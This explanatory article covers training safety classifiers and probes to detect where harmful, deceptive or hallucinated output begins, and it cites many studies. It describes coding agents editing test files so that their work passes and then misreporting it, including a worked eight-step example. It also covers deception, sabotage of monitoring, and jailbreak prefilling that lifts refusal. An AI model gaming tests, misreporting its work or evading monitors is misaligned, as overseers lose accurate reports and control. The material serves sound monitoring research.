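# Training safety classifiers to detect the start of bad behavior

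## Safety classifiers, and what counts as a transition

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt, a response or a record of actions and scores how likely it is to contain a specified unwanted behavior, such as instructions for building a weapon. Companies that offer language models run these classifiers alongside them to cut off a harmful answer or stop an autonomous program before it does damage. Developers usually give all bad material equal weight when they train and evaluate these classifiers, so the tenth sentence of a harmful answer counts as much as the first.

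There is a case for treating the first step of bad behavior differently from the steps that follow. Once a model has started writing a dangerous recipe, for example, the rest follows almost automatically, so the start is the moment worth catching. Researchers working on several separate problems have arrived at versions of this design proposal, which holds better in some settings than in others.

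### How text and actions unfold

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

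A model's next token depends partly on the tokens it has already written. If it has just written "Sure, here is how", those words are part of the input from which it computes what comes next.

An agent is a language model that can also act through tools. It writes a command, other software runs it, the result is added to the text, and the model continues from there. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot's behavior similarly, as a sequence of observations and actions over time steps. A coding agent's run is recorded as a long text. In the experiments of *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), for example, a system prompt assigns the model the role of coding agent and encourages it to reason step by step and call the available tools.

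Here, a "step" is the unit the classifier scores, which may be a token, a sentence, a turn of conversation or an agent's action. The step at which a transcript turns bad depends on the unit. For example, the same transition can occur at the 212th token, in the ninth sentence and in the second turn.

### Text classifiers and probes

The most direct kind of safety classifier is a second language model that reads the text. This works well but takes a lot of extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% more computation.

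A probe is cheaper because it reuses work the main model has already done. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, its activations or hidden state. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds a constant and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p_t=\sigma(w^\top h_t+b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters learned in training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. *PGuard* (2026) uses the hidden state at a token to assess the text so far, in the same pass through the model that predicts the next token.

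A probe gives one score per token, but each score also depends on the preceding text, because $h_t$ does. This is useful because harm often lies in how the parts of a conversation combine. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who asks for a synthesis of hydrochloric acid as a riddle about "winter's breath". The answer looks like poetry to a reader who hasn't seen the question. When the researchers replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single text classifier that sees both together, human attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often (2 in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000).

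### Judging the whole, or watching it happen

A classifier can wait until the response is complete, when it has all the context, and give one verdict. But by then, as *Kelp* (2025) objects, the user may already have read the harmful part. Waiting is riskier with agents, because they can take actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database. The final response can also be misleading. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defenses against them, it may be safe while the agent's planning, memory or tool interactions remain compromised.

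A classifier can instead score the transcript as it grows. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents one classifier that reads finished responses and another that scores every token as it arrives. The live version scores about two points lower on F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. *SentGuard* (2026) falls between the two by checking one sentence at a time. The system holds each sentence in a hidden buffer until it has been checked, while the model writes the next one. No live classifier can see text that hasn't been written yet, and *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common errors to this limit, blocking text that is sensitive but harmless and letting jailbreaks through.

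Step-by-step scores still need a rule for turning them into a decision, and the obvious rules have known faults. Averaging over a long input dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage. *Before the Last Token* found that evidence visible earlier in a prompt had often disappeared by the last token, so reading only that token can miss it. In the same experiments, taking the highest score at any position caused false alarms on safe prompts, and a hidden Markov model did better. That model treats the sequence as moving between unobserved states, so it takes the order of the evidence into account.

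### States, onsets and continuations

That notion of a state makes the vocabulary precise. Let $y_t=0$ if step $t$ is acceptable and $y_t=1$ if it is bad. The sequence $y_1,y_2,\dots,y_T$ is the state sequence of the transcript, and its entries are the state labels. The onset is the first bad step:

$$\theta=\min\{t:y_t=1\}$$

A transcript that never turns bad has no onset (by convention, $\theta=\infty$). The onset label is 1 at step $\theta$ and 0 everywhere else. Bad steps after $\theta$ are the continuation. A transition is any change of state between neighboring steps, but here it means a change from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise. A change from 1 to 0 is a recovery, as when the model breaks off the recipe and refuses, or the agent restores the file it altered and tells the user. If the behavior then starts again, the transcript has two transitions to bad but only one onset.

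Several live classifiers are trained as if output that becomes unsafe stays unsafe. Qwen3Guard's developers label the first unsafe token and every later token unsafe. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) does the same, using 0 before the onset and 1 from there on, and Kelp adds a training penalty that enforces a benign-then-harmful order. This matters little for a chatbot filter, because the filter ends the response at the first alarm. But an agent may work for hours, and if it repairs its mistake at step 40, these labels still mark step 400 as bad.

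State labels mix the probability of turning bad, $P(y_t=1\mid y_{t-1}=0)$, with the probability of staying bad, $P(y_t=1\mid y_{t-1}=1)$. Suppose the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.95. A run of bad steps then lasts 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps on average, so 19 of every 20 bad steps continue a run that has already started. Always guessing that the state is the same as at the previous step would be right about 99.8% of the time over a long record, but it would miss every change from good to bad.

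The numbers are invented, and the model behind them is crude because it uses only the last label, while real behavior depends on all the preceding text. For example, a successful jailbreak prompt may make the chance of turning bad close to one at the first sentence, in which case the transition is neither rare nor surprising to anyone who has read the prompt.

### Where the proposal turns up

Papers with quite different aims distinguish the start of bad output from its continuation. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, study factual errors. They call the later tokens of a false passage "conditional" because they depend on the error the model has already made, and they found the first token far easier to detect. In content moderation, *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, introduces a benchmark focused on the transition from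 safe to unsafe text, where a good classifier raises no alarm during the safe opening and raises one promptly after the transition. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares the position of the classifier's alarm with the first token that human annotators marked unsafe.

These projects' recommendations differ. Training a classifier on onset labels, or giving the onset extra weight, is a stronger step than measuring the classifier at the onset, and does not follow from it. Qwen3Guard's developers put effort into locating the onset but use it only as the boundary between two blocks of state labels.

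### An eight-step example

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function without changing the test file. The agent cannot get the last of the five tests to pass. Each step is one action.

| Step | What the agent does | State label | Onset label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the function and its tests | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Rewrites the function | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Runs the tests; four of five pass | 0 | 0 |
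| 4 | Tries another fix and runs them again; four of five pass | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Changes the expected value in the failing test | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Runs the tests; all five pass | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Reports that all five tests pass | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Deletes temporary files and saves the work | 1 | 0 |

The transcript is invented, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests and expected outputs among the known shortcuts of coding agents. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) elicited similar behavior by giving agents 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. In the main experiment, three of five models cheated, in a total of 264 episodes. Mostly they wrote the solution to fit the bad test. In 27 episodes they edited the test file despite an explicit instruction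 not to, and one model misleadingly described this in its report as having "fixed a bug".

After the edit at step 5, the tests predictably pass at step 6, and the agent reports that they pass and then tidies up. Steps 6 to 8 could have been identical if step 5 had been a genuine repair of the function. Three of the four bad state labels are on these steps, but a classifier given each action in isolation would have nothing to learn from them. A classifier given the whole history can score them correctly, but only by detecting the edit at step 5.

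Steps 6 and 8 are labeled 1 because, by convention, the episode stays bad until the agent undoes or discloses the edit. An annotator who judged each action separately would label both steps 0, and the transcript would then wrongly show a recovery at step 6, when the agent had neither undone nor disclosed the edit.

Step 7 is harder to dismiss as routine. The statement is narrowly true, since the tests do pass, but it deceives by omission. The agent could also have admitted the tampering at this step. Among the models Ozer and Nti tested, Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of 120. Concealment after cheating is thus partly a new choice. Because an onset is always the onset of a particular behavior, a classifier for deception should place it at step 7, while a classifier for test tampering should place it at step 5.

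### Onsets of jailbreaks, deception and sabotage

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, typically to extract harmful information. The attack is in the user's text, but the classifier has to catch the model's compliance. The onset is therefore the first token or sentence of the response that supplies forbidden content or, in a long conversation, the first turn in which the model gives what it should have refused. According to the SingProbe paper, most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start.

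Deception means leading someone to a false belief, whether through a false statement or a misleading omission. Researchers define it differently, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) notes that definitions of deception, persuasion and manipulation overlap. The visible onset is the first misleading statement. A monitor that can read the model's reasoning or activations may find an earlier onset, the point where the model settles on misleading. Anthropic tried something similar in 2024 with linear probes that predict when a model with a deliberately planted hidden goal will "defect" and act on that goal.

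Sabotage means subverting someone's measurements, oversight or decisions. Its onset is the first action that does this, such as switching off a log or altering the script that grades an experiment. The edited test in the example is a small case, since it corrupts a measurement the user relies on. The onset can be less clear in larger cases. For example, ten small changes to a monitoring system may together disable it even though each is defensible alone, and deciding which change began the sabotage is then a judgment call.

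## Why the first bad step can be more telling than the ones after it

Suppose a monitor has to judge which of two models wrote a transcript. One is the normal model, $N$. The other, $M$, is a version that sometimes misbehaves, perhaps because someone has trained a hidden goal into it. The evidence for $M$ is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the transcript is under $M$ than under $N$. Since the probability of a text is a product of conditional probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and the evidence divides into one term per step:

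$$\log\frac{M(x_1,\dots,x_T)}{N(x_1,\dots,x_T)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{M(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{N(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ means everything before step $t$. A step is evidence for $M$ if $M$ was more likely than the other model to take it. If both models were equally likely to take it, the step adds no evidence, however bad it looks. With natural logarithms, the evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

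Now suppose the transcript contains a broken rule. $M$ takes this first bad step with probability 0.1 and $N$ with probability 0.001, so the step adds ln(0.1/0.001), or 4.6 nats, of evidence for $M$. Ten more bad steps follow, each with probability 0.95 under $M$ and 0.90 under $N$, because even a normal model usually carries on from what it has already written. Each adds only 0.054 nats, for a total of 0.54, so the first bad step supplies about nine tenths of the evidence. If one transcript in a thousand comes from $M$, the first bad step raises the probability of $M$ from 0.1% to about 9%, and the next ten raise it to about 15%.

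Much depends on the 0.90. The last row of the table shows what happens if the normal model usually stops and corrects itself instead.

| Steps | Probability under $M$ | Probability under $N$ | Nats per step | Total nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.1 | 0.001 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Ten continuation steps, normal model carries on | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.054 | 0.54 |
| Ten continuation steps, normal model usually recovers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.56 | 15.6 |

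If a normal model recovers after a bad step, three continuation steps together provide more evidence than the onset. Even when each continuation step provides only 0.054 nats, 86 of them together outweigh the onset, and an agent's run can easily be that long.

Good behavior is also evidence. If $M$ breaks the rule at one opportunity in ten, each opportunity without a lapse adds ln(0.9/0.999), or −0.10 nats, so 45 of them cancel one lapse.

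The argument holds for real models only if the first bad step is much more likely under $M$ than under $N$, and both models are about equally likely to carry on once that step is in the text.

### The first token of a false passage

Factual errors offer the most direct evidence. Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked the hallucinations, meaning passages that the documents contradict or do not support. Snel and Oh studied answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, all open models. They ran each model over its own answers to recover its logits, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities. From the logits they computed several signals for every token, including entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible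 next tokens.

They then grouped the false tokens by position within the passage and tested how well each signal distinguished the tokens at each position from ordinary ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a random false token scores higher than a random ordinary token, so 0.5 is chance. For the first token, entropy and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the chosen token was) came close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every signal was only slightly better than chance. The median false passage was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model, so the signals barely worked on most of the false text.

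The 0.8 is an average, and when Snel and Oh computed the score separately for each response, the first token stood out clearly in some and hardly at all in others. Some false passages begin without a sign of uncertainty. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a RAGTruth answer with an unsupported paragraph on baking hard-boiled eggs. Two measures based on token probabilities ranked that answer near the bottom percentile of risk.

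The comparison may also make the first token look more telling than it is. Many ordinary tokens are easy to predict, such as those in the middle of a common phrase, while a false passage often begins with a name, a number or a new claim. A date, for example, is hard to predict whether it is right or wrong, so a stricter test would compare the first token of a false claim with the first token of a true one. Snel and Oh did check that ordinary tokens at similar positions in the response don't show the same pattern, but that controls only for position. They also pooled all types of error and did not build a working detector.

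Entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio either, because it involves only one model. It shows that the model often had several likely options at the first false token and few afterwards. This fits the part of the argument about continuation, which is that the steps after the first bad one are predictable. It provides little evidence about whether a misbehaving model would take that first step more often than a normal one.

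### How false passages persist

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), Itkin fitted a two-state Markov chain to RAGTruth, so that the probability of each label depends only on the label before it. Based on counts of every pair of neighboring labels in the training texts, a token was false with probability 0.0044 after a true token and 0.907 after a false one, over 200 times as high. At these rates, a false passage lasts about 11 tokens on average. Making each label depend on the previous two, three or four labels improved the fit by only about 0.3% for each added label.

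Given these two rates, the start of a false passage carries −ln 0.0044, or 5.4 nats, of surprise for someone who knows the label so far, while each further false token carries 0.1 nats. The return to true text carries 2.4 nats, so the end of a bad passage is also informative, which matters for any system that tracks recovery.

But these facts are about labels, and a monitor has to work from the text. The chain would have the same two rates even if onsets looked exactly like ordinary text. It shows that continuation is predictable given the state, but Snel and Oh's result is needed to show that the onset can be detected from the text.

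The chain also fits the passage lengths only roughly. In a companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), Itkin gives slightly different rates, 0.006 and 0.902, and a median passage length of five words. A chain with those rates would have a median of seven. Real passages therefore vary more in length than the chain predicts, with many very short ones and some long ones.

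The same paper shows that later tokens are hard to detect only for a classifier without memory. Itkin computed 33 features for each word without using the internals of the model that wrote the text. A simple classifier that scored each word separately reached an AUROC of 0.730. A recurrent network, which carries information from word to word, reached 0.840 with the same features. When Itkin shuffled the words before training and testing, the network fell to 0.791, so almost half of its advantage came from word order. The network can use evidence from a telling word to score the less telling words near it. This network read the text in both directions. A version that read only forwards, as a live monitor must, reached 0.802. Even a telling onset is easy to miss, since Itkin's live detectors caught fewer than a third of onsets under a tight limit on false alarms.

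### Does an error cause the errors after it?

False tokens could cluster because one error leads to others, or because some questions produce errors throughout the answer. The argument relies on the first explanation, but RAGTruth's labels can't distinguish between the two.

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) held the prompt fixed and sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon, the former capital. In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar compared this way, the model's predictions in the correct and false runs clearly differed right after the first sampled token.

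Akarlar then overwrote the activations of a correct run, at one layer and one token, with those of a false run on the same prompt and let the model continue. At the most effective layer, this turned 87.5% of correct runs false. The reverse operation repaired at most 33.3% of false runs. Averaged over all 28 layers, the figures were 68.5% and 16.0%. Repair worked better when Akarlar applied it to more tokens. At one layer, the success rate rose from 12.5% with one token to 33.3% with four.

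The argument would predict this asymmetry, but the evidence for it is thin. Each figure rests on 24 trials, and picking the best of 28 layers inflates both maxima. The 95% confidence interval for the best repair rate runs from 18% to 53%. More seriously, all the control conditions concern repair, so they don't measure how often a correct run would have turned false without any intervention. That could be often, since resampling these prompts gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time. Akarlar also swapped activations rather than words, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does after reading a false sentence.

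The same data give some support to the other explanation. Akarlar classes 13 of the 61 prompts as always producing false answers, and nine of those are about things that don't exist, such as invented treaties. A probe that read the model's activations before it had written anything predicted each prompt's error rate well (a correlation of 0.78), mainly by distinguishing between kinds of prompt. If the prompt has already determined the outcome, the first false token gives a monitor no new information.

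### The same measurement on harmful and deceptive output

Hallucination is only a proxy for the behaviors that safety classifiers target. A model that invents a date is often uncertain about it, which entropy detects, but a model that lies may have the true answer available and so need not be uncertain at the first false word. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be true. Low ratings identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had demanded falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when it had not. The models could thus often rate a deceptive answer as probably false, unlike in the usual picture of a hallucination.

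Nobody seems to have repeated Snel and Oh's measurement on harmful or deceptive output. Asad and colleagues recorded token probabilities but averaged them over each response, which hides any differences between positions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a deception probe's score at every token, but only for one pair of answers. The first difficulty with harmful text is finding where the harm begins. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a benchmark of 813 unsafe responses that marks the sentence where the harm begins, but notes that these sentences typically open with neutral wording, so the exact token is still undefined.

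Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the closest measurement in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the versions their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran both versions of each model over the same text. At each token they computed the KL divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two versions' predictions. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the base model did, like the 0.95 and 0.90 in the example.

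Their behavioral tests also showed that the first few words of an answer largely determined what followed. As the researchers supplied longer openings of a harmful answer, the rate at which the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when no opening was required, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

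However, the first tokens of a response are rarely the first harmful ones. In *Kelp*, another language model found the first harmful word in each sample, and that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of samples. The peak that Qi and colleagues measured therefore marks the decision to comply. A classifier trained on the first harmful word would learn from a later point, where the two versions may already agree.

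The peak also depends on how developers train the model. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which raised the divergence at later tokens. Two recent training methods change the pattern in different ways:

- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before committing to an answer. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions builds up during the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and then fades. One step is still decisive, but it isn't the first.
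- *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety. On safety prompts, the trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout the output. It stays low on general prompts, so a change of style is an unlikely explanation. If the same holds on harmful answers, later steps remain informative, as in the last row of the table.

A smaller piece of evidence also suggests accumulation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the probabilities that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave to one harmful answer, a wish to kill dangerous humans. The versions were the base model, the aligned model, and a misaligned model that earlier researchers had made by training the aligned one on insecure code. The aligned model's probability for the answer fell further behind as the wording became more unethical, so the evidence was spread over more than one token. The comparison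 covers only one sentence, so it can't establish a pattern.

*Before the Last Token* examined jailbreaks that a probe had missed when it read only the final token. Where the researchers could find the original harmful request inside the jailbreak, the probe's peak score on that request was between 0.946 and 0.998, depending on the model. By the final token, the score had dropped to between 0.12 and 0.17. Low final scores were expected, because the researchers had selected jailbreaks that the probe missed at that token. On plain harmful requests without a jailbreak, the final score stayed above 0.9. Users wrote all of this text, so the results show where a probe detects harm in a prompt, but not where a model starts to behave badly.

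### Two questions a classifier may answer

"Has this model departed from normal behavior?" and "Is this text harmful?" sound alike, but they call for different evidence.

The log-likelihood ratio measures departure from normal behavior, but calculating it requires a copy of $M$, which a monitor seldom has. The monitor can instead use surprise, $-\log N(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, which measures how improbable a step is for the normal model. *CENTRY* (2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about drug interactions, usually cautiously. The monitor assigns a probability of 0.04 to a confident answer without sources, so such an answer has a surprise of −ln 0.04, or 3.2 nats, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 2.5. This shows that the system has behaved unusually, but the answer could still be correct and harmless. Surprise is also less informative than the ratio, because a harmless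 word with probability 0.001 under both models has a surprise of 6.9 nats but a log-likelihood ratio of zero.

A content filter looks for harm in the text itself, so the later steps of a harmful document are clear evidence. The seventh step of a recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous even if anyone could have predicted it from the sixth, and a reader who opened the document at that page would recognize the danger. Later steps may even be better evidence than the first, because the first step often tells the reader little and the danger grows as details accumulate.

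Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, encountered this difference when they needed harm labels for individual words. They ran harmful answers through an aligned model and an uncensored version of it, and labeled a token harmful if the probabilities the two models gave it differed by at least 0.5. They inspected these labels and judged them unreliable, so they had a language model pick out harmful sentences and then labeled the content words in them, such as nouns and verbs. A small classifier reached an F1 of 97.9 when trained on the second set of labels, compared with 89.9 when trained on the first. The harmful words were spread roughly evenly over the responses, not concentrated at the start.

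This is suggestive, but it isn't a clean test of the log-likelihood ratio, because Li and colleagues compared differences between probabilities. Their threshold would have missed the onset in the worked example, where the two probabilities (0.1 and 0.001) differ by only 0.099. The even spread also partly reflects the labeling rule, which marks every content word in a harmful sentence, whether or not the word is harmful by itself.

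A filter that blocks weapons recipes should learn from the middle of the recipe, because it may miss the beginning or receive only an excerpt. But a monitor that checks a coding agent for tampering learns much less from the steps after the agent edits a test.

### Where the argument fails

Some behavior turns bad so gradually that no step stands out. For example, an assistant might become slightly more flattering with each of 50 replies, each 1.2 times as likely under $M$ as under $N$. The log-likelihood ratios add up to 9.1 nats, twice the onset's contribution in the worked example, but each reply contributes only about 0.18. An annotator could still mark a first bad reply, but the choice would be nearly arbitrary, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn mostly noise.

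The first bad step can look innocent until later steps explain it, which is a frequent problem with agents. Suppose an agent copies a customer list to a temporary folder and then uploads the folder to an outside address. Normal agents copy files all the time, so the evidence of bad behavior comes almost entirely from the upload. An annotator who knows the ending may still label the copy as the first bad step. A classifier that sees only the steps so far would then learn to flag ordinary copying.

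Sometimes the user writes the first bad step. Open models and some commercial interfaces let a user supply the opening of the response, as Qi and colleagues did in their tests. Those tokens aren't evidence about the model, so the sum must leave them out and start with the model's own next step. If a normal model continues the bad behavior half the time and $M$ does so 95% of the time, continuing adds 0.64 nats to the sum and stopping subtracts 2.3, so stopping is stronger evidence than continuing. A content filter, by contrast, should treat the supplied opening as harmful no matter who wrote it.

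Finally, the onset loses its value if the normal model was likely to misbehave anyway, as it is after a successful jailbreak prompt. If the chance of compliance is then 0.90 under $N$ and 0.95 under $M$, the first harmful sentence adds 0.054 nats, no more than any later one. The same problem arises if $N$ is a deployed model that routinely cheats when it can't pass its tests, because the ratio can only reveal departures from $N$'s usual conduct, which includes the cheating.

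A developer could instead choose as $N$ a model that behaves acceptably, but then every other difference between the two models also affects the ratio. Giordani measured this by scoring 400 answers from each of several datasets. The misaligned version's log probability was on average 71 nats higher than the aligned version's on harmful answers from one dataset, and 44 nats higher on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. A monitor using that ratio would have attributed harmless, accurate answers to the misaligned model with near certainty. For the ratio to be useful, $M$ and $N$ have to be alike in almost everything except the misbehavior.

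## Locating the onset and labeling what follows

A developer has to locate the onset before training a classifier on it, but *SingProbe Technical Report* points out that most of the usual datasets have only one label for each whole response. Copying that label onto every token mislabels many tokens. When Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence of about 12,700 harmful responses, it labeled only 46% of the sentences harmful.

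A developer could also train on the last token alone, because by then the response is complete and its label applies. *Kelp* argues that this teaches the classifier to recognize harm only at the end. Training does nothing to stabilize the scores on earlier tokens, where a single false alarm would stop the response. *Kelp* instead pushes the scores of the last few tokens toward the response's label and those of the first few toward benign, and the classifier learns where to switch between them. This needs no new annotation, but it assumes that harmful answers start benign and end harmful, which isn't true of those that close with harmless advice.

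### Qwen3Guard's boundary token

Qwen3Guard's developers estimated the onset automatically. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they began with responses already labeled unsafe or "controversial", their term for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. They processed each response as follows:

1. For each token, take the prefix that ends there, meaning all of the response up to that point, and have several language models write continuations of it.
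2. Have the version of Qwen3Guard that reads finished responses judge the prefix together with each continuation. The prefix passes this test if at least 85% of the results are unsafe or controversial.
3. Show each prefix that passes to another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with instructions to judge only the text in front of it and not to guess what comes next.
4. Take the first token whose prefix passes both tests as the boundary. Give that token and all later ones the response's original label, and treat the earlier ones as safe.

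If $r_i$ is the share of bad results for the prefix ending at token $i$, and $j_i$ is 1 when the judge finds that prefix unsafe, the estimated onset is

$$\hat\theta=\min\{i: r_i\ge 0.85 \text{ and } j_i=1\}$$

The developers chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotators in pilot experiments.

The judge is necessary because $r_i$ forecasts whether the response will turn harmful, so it can be high before any harmful text appears. If a jailbreak makes nine in ten continuations harmful whatever the first word is, an opening "Sure" passes the 85% test. In Qwen's test data, one response to a question about how to poison oneself with carbon monoxide begins with a sentence listing common sources of the gas, as a safety leaflet might. Human annotators placed the onset at the second sentence, where the response turns to methods, but a forecast could easily have placed it at the first.

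The design follows earlier work on mathematics from the same company. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, classifiers that score each step of a solution. They labeled the same 860,000 samples in two ways, by sampling continuations and by having a language model check each step. On a benchmark for finding the first error, the model trained on sampled continuations reached an average F1 of 40.1, and the one trained on the checker's labels reached 46.5. A model trained on human labels reached 56.5 with less than a third as many samples. They concluded that sampled continuations measure how likely a solution is to reach the right answer rather than whether the current step is correct.

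The two questions have different answers whenever a model corrects itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates how a wrong step can get a high score because the model later repairs it, and how a correct step can get a low score because the model makes a mistake later. Qwen3Guard's procedure is less likely to make the first error because it evaluates the prefix along with the continuation, whereas in mathematics only the final answer decides whether a continuation counts as a success. Harmful text in the prefix should therefore still count even if the continuation turns into a refusal.

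The two projects also combine their tests differently. Zhang and colleagues discarded every solution where the two methods located the error in different places, which left about 40% of the data. Qwen3Guard's developers kept going through the tokens until both tests agreed. Their boundary therefore never comes before the one either test would give alone, and if one test detects harm late, the procedure labels some harmful tokens safe.

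Sampling from every prefix takes a lot of compute, an objection also raised in the SingProbe report. For *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used about 23,000 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps of mathematics with eight continuations each, or roughly 80 seconds of GPU time per step. Each step is a unit of reasoning, whereas Qwen3Guard's procedure samples at every token. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. When Yang and colleagues labeled 1,000 solutions with two models, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and on fewer in long solutions. Using several models, as Qwen did, should reduce this problem but multiplies the compute needed.

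### Labeling harmful words

Li and colleagues tried cheaper labeling methods for the Streaming Content Monitor, their live classifier. Besides the likelihood differences and the part-of-speech rule described earlier, they asked GPT-4o-mini to make a harmful response harmless by removing as few words as possible, and labeled the removed words harmful. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the monitor on each set of labels.

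| How the words got their labels | Precision on harmful responses | Recall on harmful responses | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large likelihood difference between an aligned and an uncensored model | 81.8 | 99.2 | 89.9 |
| Deletion by a language model | 92.8 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| Content words in harmful sentences (part-of-speech rule) | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.9 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses. Training on likelihood differences produced a monitor that caught almost every harmful response but flagged 17% of the benign ones. Deletion led to fewer false alarms but more misses, and the part-of-speech rule kept both low.

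However, all these scores are for whole responses, so they show which labels make the better response filter but not which ones find the onset. The monitor classifies a response as harmful once it has flagged a certain number of tokens (four, in the main experiments with this model size), so it can score well without correctly identifying the first harmful word. The prompt that Li and colleagues used for deletion includes the example "Financial gain, such as insurance fraud or property theft." Deletion removes "fraud" and "theft", which puts the onset at the sixth word. If the sentence counts as harmful, the part-of-speech rule puts the onset at "Financial". Neither choice is clearly wrong, because the harm lies in the whole phrase.

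### Why human annotators marked sentences

Human annotators, too, often disagree about which token starts the harm. To test how quickly their live classifier reacts, Qwen3Guard's developers therefore split each response into sentences and asked annotators to mark the first one in which the content becomes unsafe or controversial. They dropped the responses on which annotators disagreed, which left 813 ordinary responses and 569 that included the model's reasoning. In about 86% of the ordinary responses, the classifier's first alarm fell in the marked sentence.

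Sentence labels can't show whether the boundary token is correctly placed within its sentence, which matters if a developer wants to train on that token alone. Dropping the disputed responses also probably removed many gradual or ambiguous onsets, making the test set easier than real use. *SentGuard* uses sentences for both training and testing, which avoids a mismatch between the two. Its developers converted conversations into prefixes that each end at a sentence boundary and labeled every prefix.

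In *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked individual tokens in 300 responses chosen because the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard's live classifier and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to flag responses well before the marked onset. NExT-Guard's developers think this happens because training on token labels makes classifiers overreact to keywords. Their own method, which uses no token labels, followed the human onsets more closely. But bad labels are only one possible cause. Li and colleagues trained the Streaming Content Monitor to anticipate harm from incomplete text, so its early flags are partly intended.

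Even if annotators agreed perfectly on where an error starts, their labels would depend on a convention for what counts as the start. In mathematics, where errors are better defined than harm, *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to flag the first step that lacks a justification. The benchmark it uses counts a missing justification as an error only if the solution's validity depends on it. During training, the number of flags placed before the benchmark's first error rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in convention may explain the rise, but doesn't test this. If so, the verifier looked worse on the benchmark because it was learning its own labels better. A team that monitors coding agents also has to choose a convention. It could place the onset of tampering at the edit to the test file, or at the earlier reasoning in which the agent decides to make the edit. A classifier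 trained under one convention will seem to flag tampering too early or too late when it is evaluated under the other.

### Four treatments of the steps after the onset

Once the onset is located, the developer still has to decide what to do with the steps that follow it. The developer can label them bad too, drop them from the training data, count them as negatives (examples the classifier should not flag), or give them a class of their own. The table repeats the coding agent's eight steps from the earlier example and adds a ninth in which the agent recovers.

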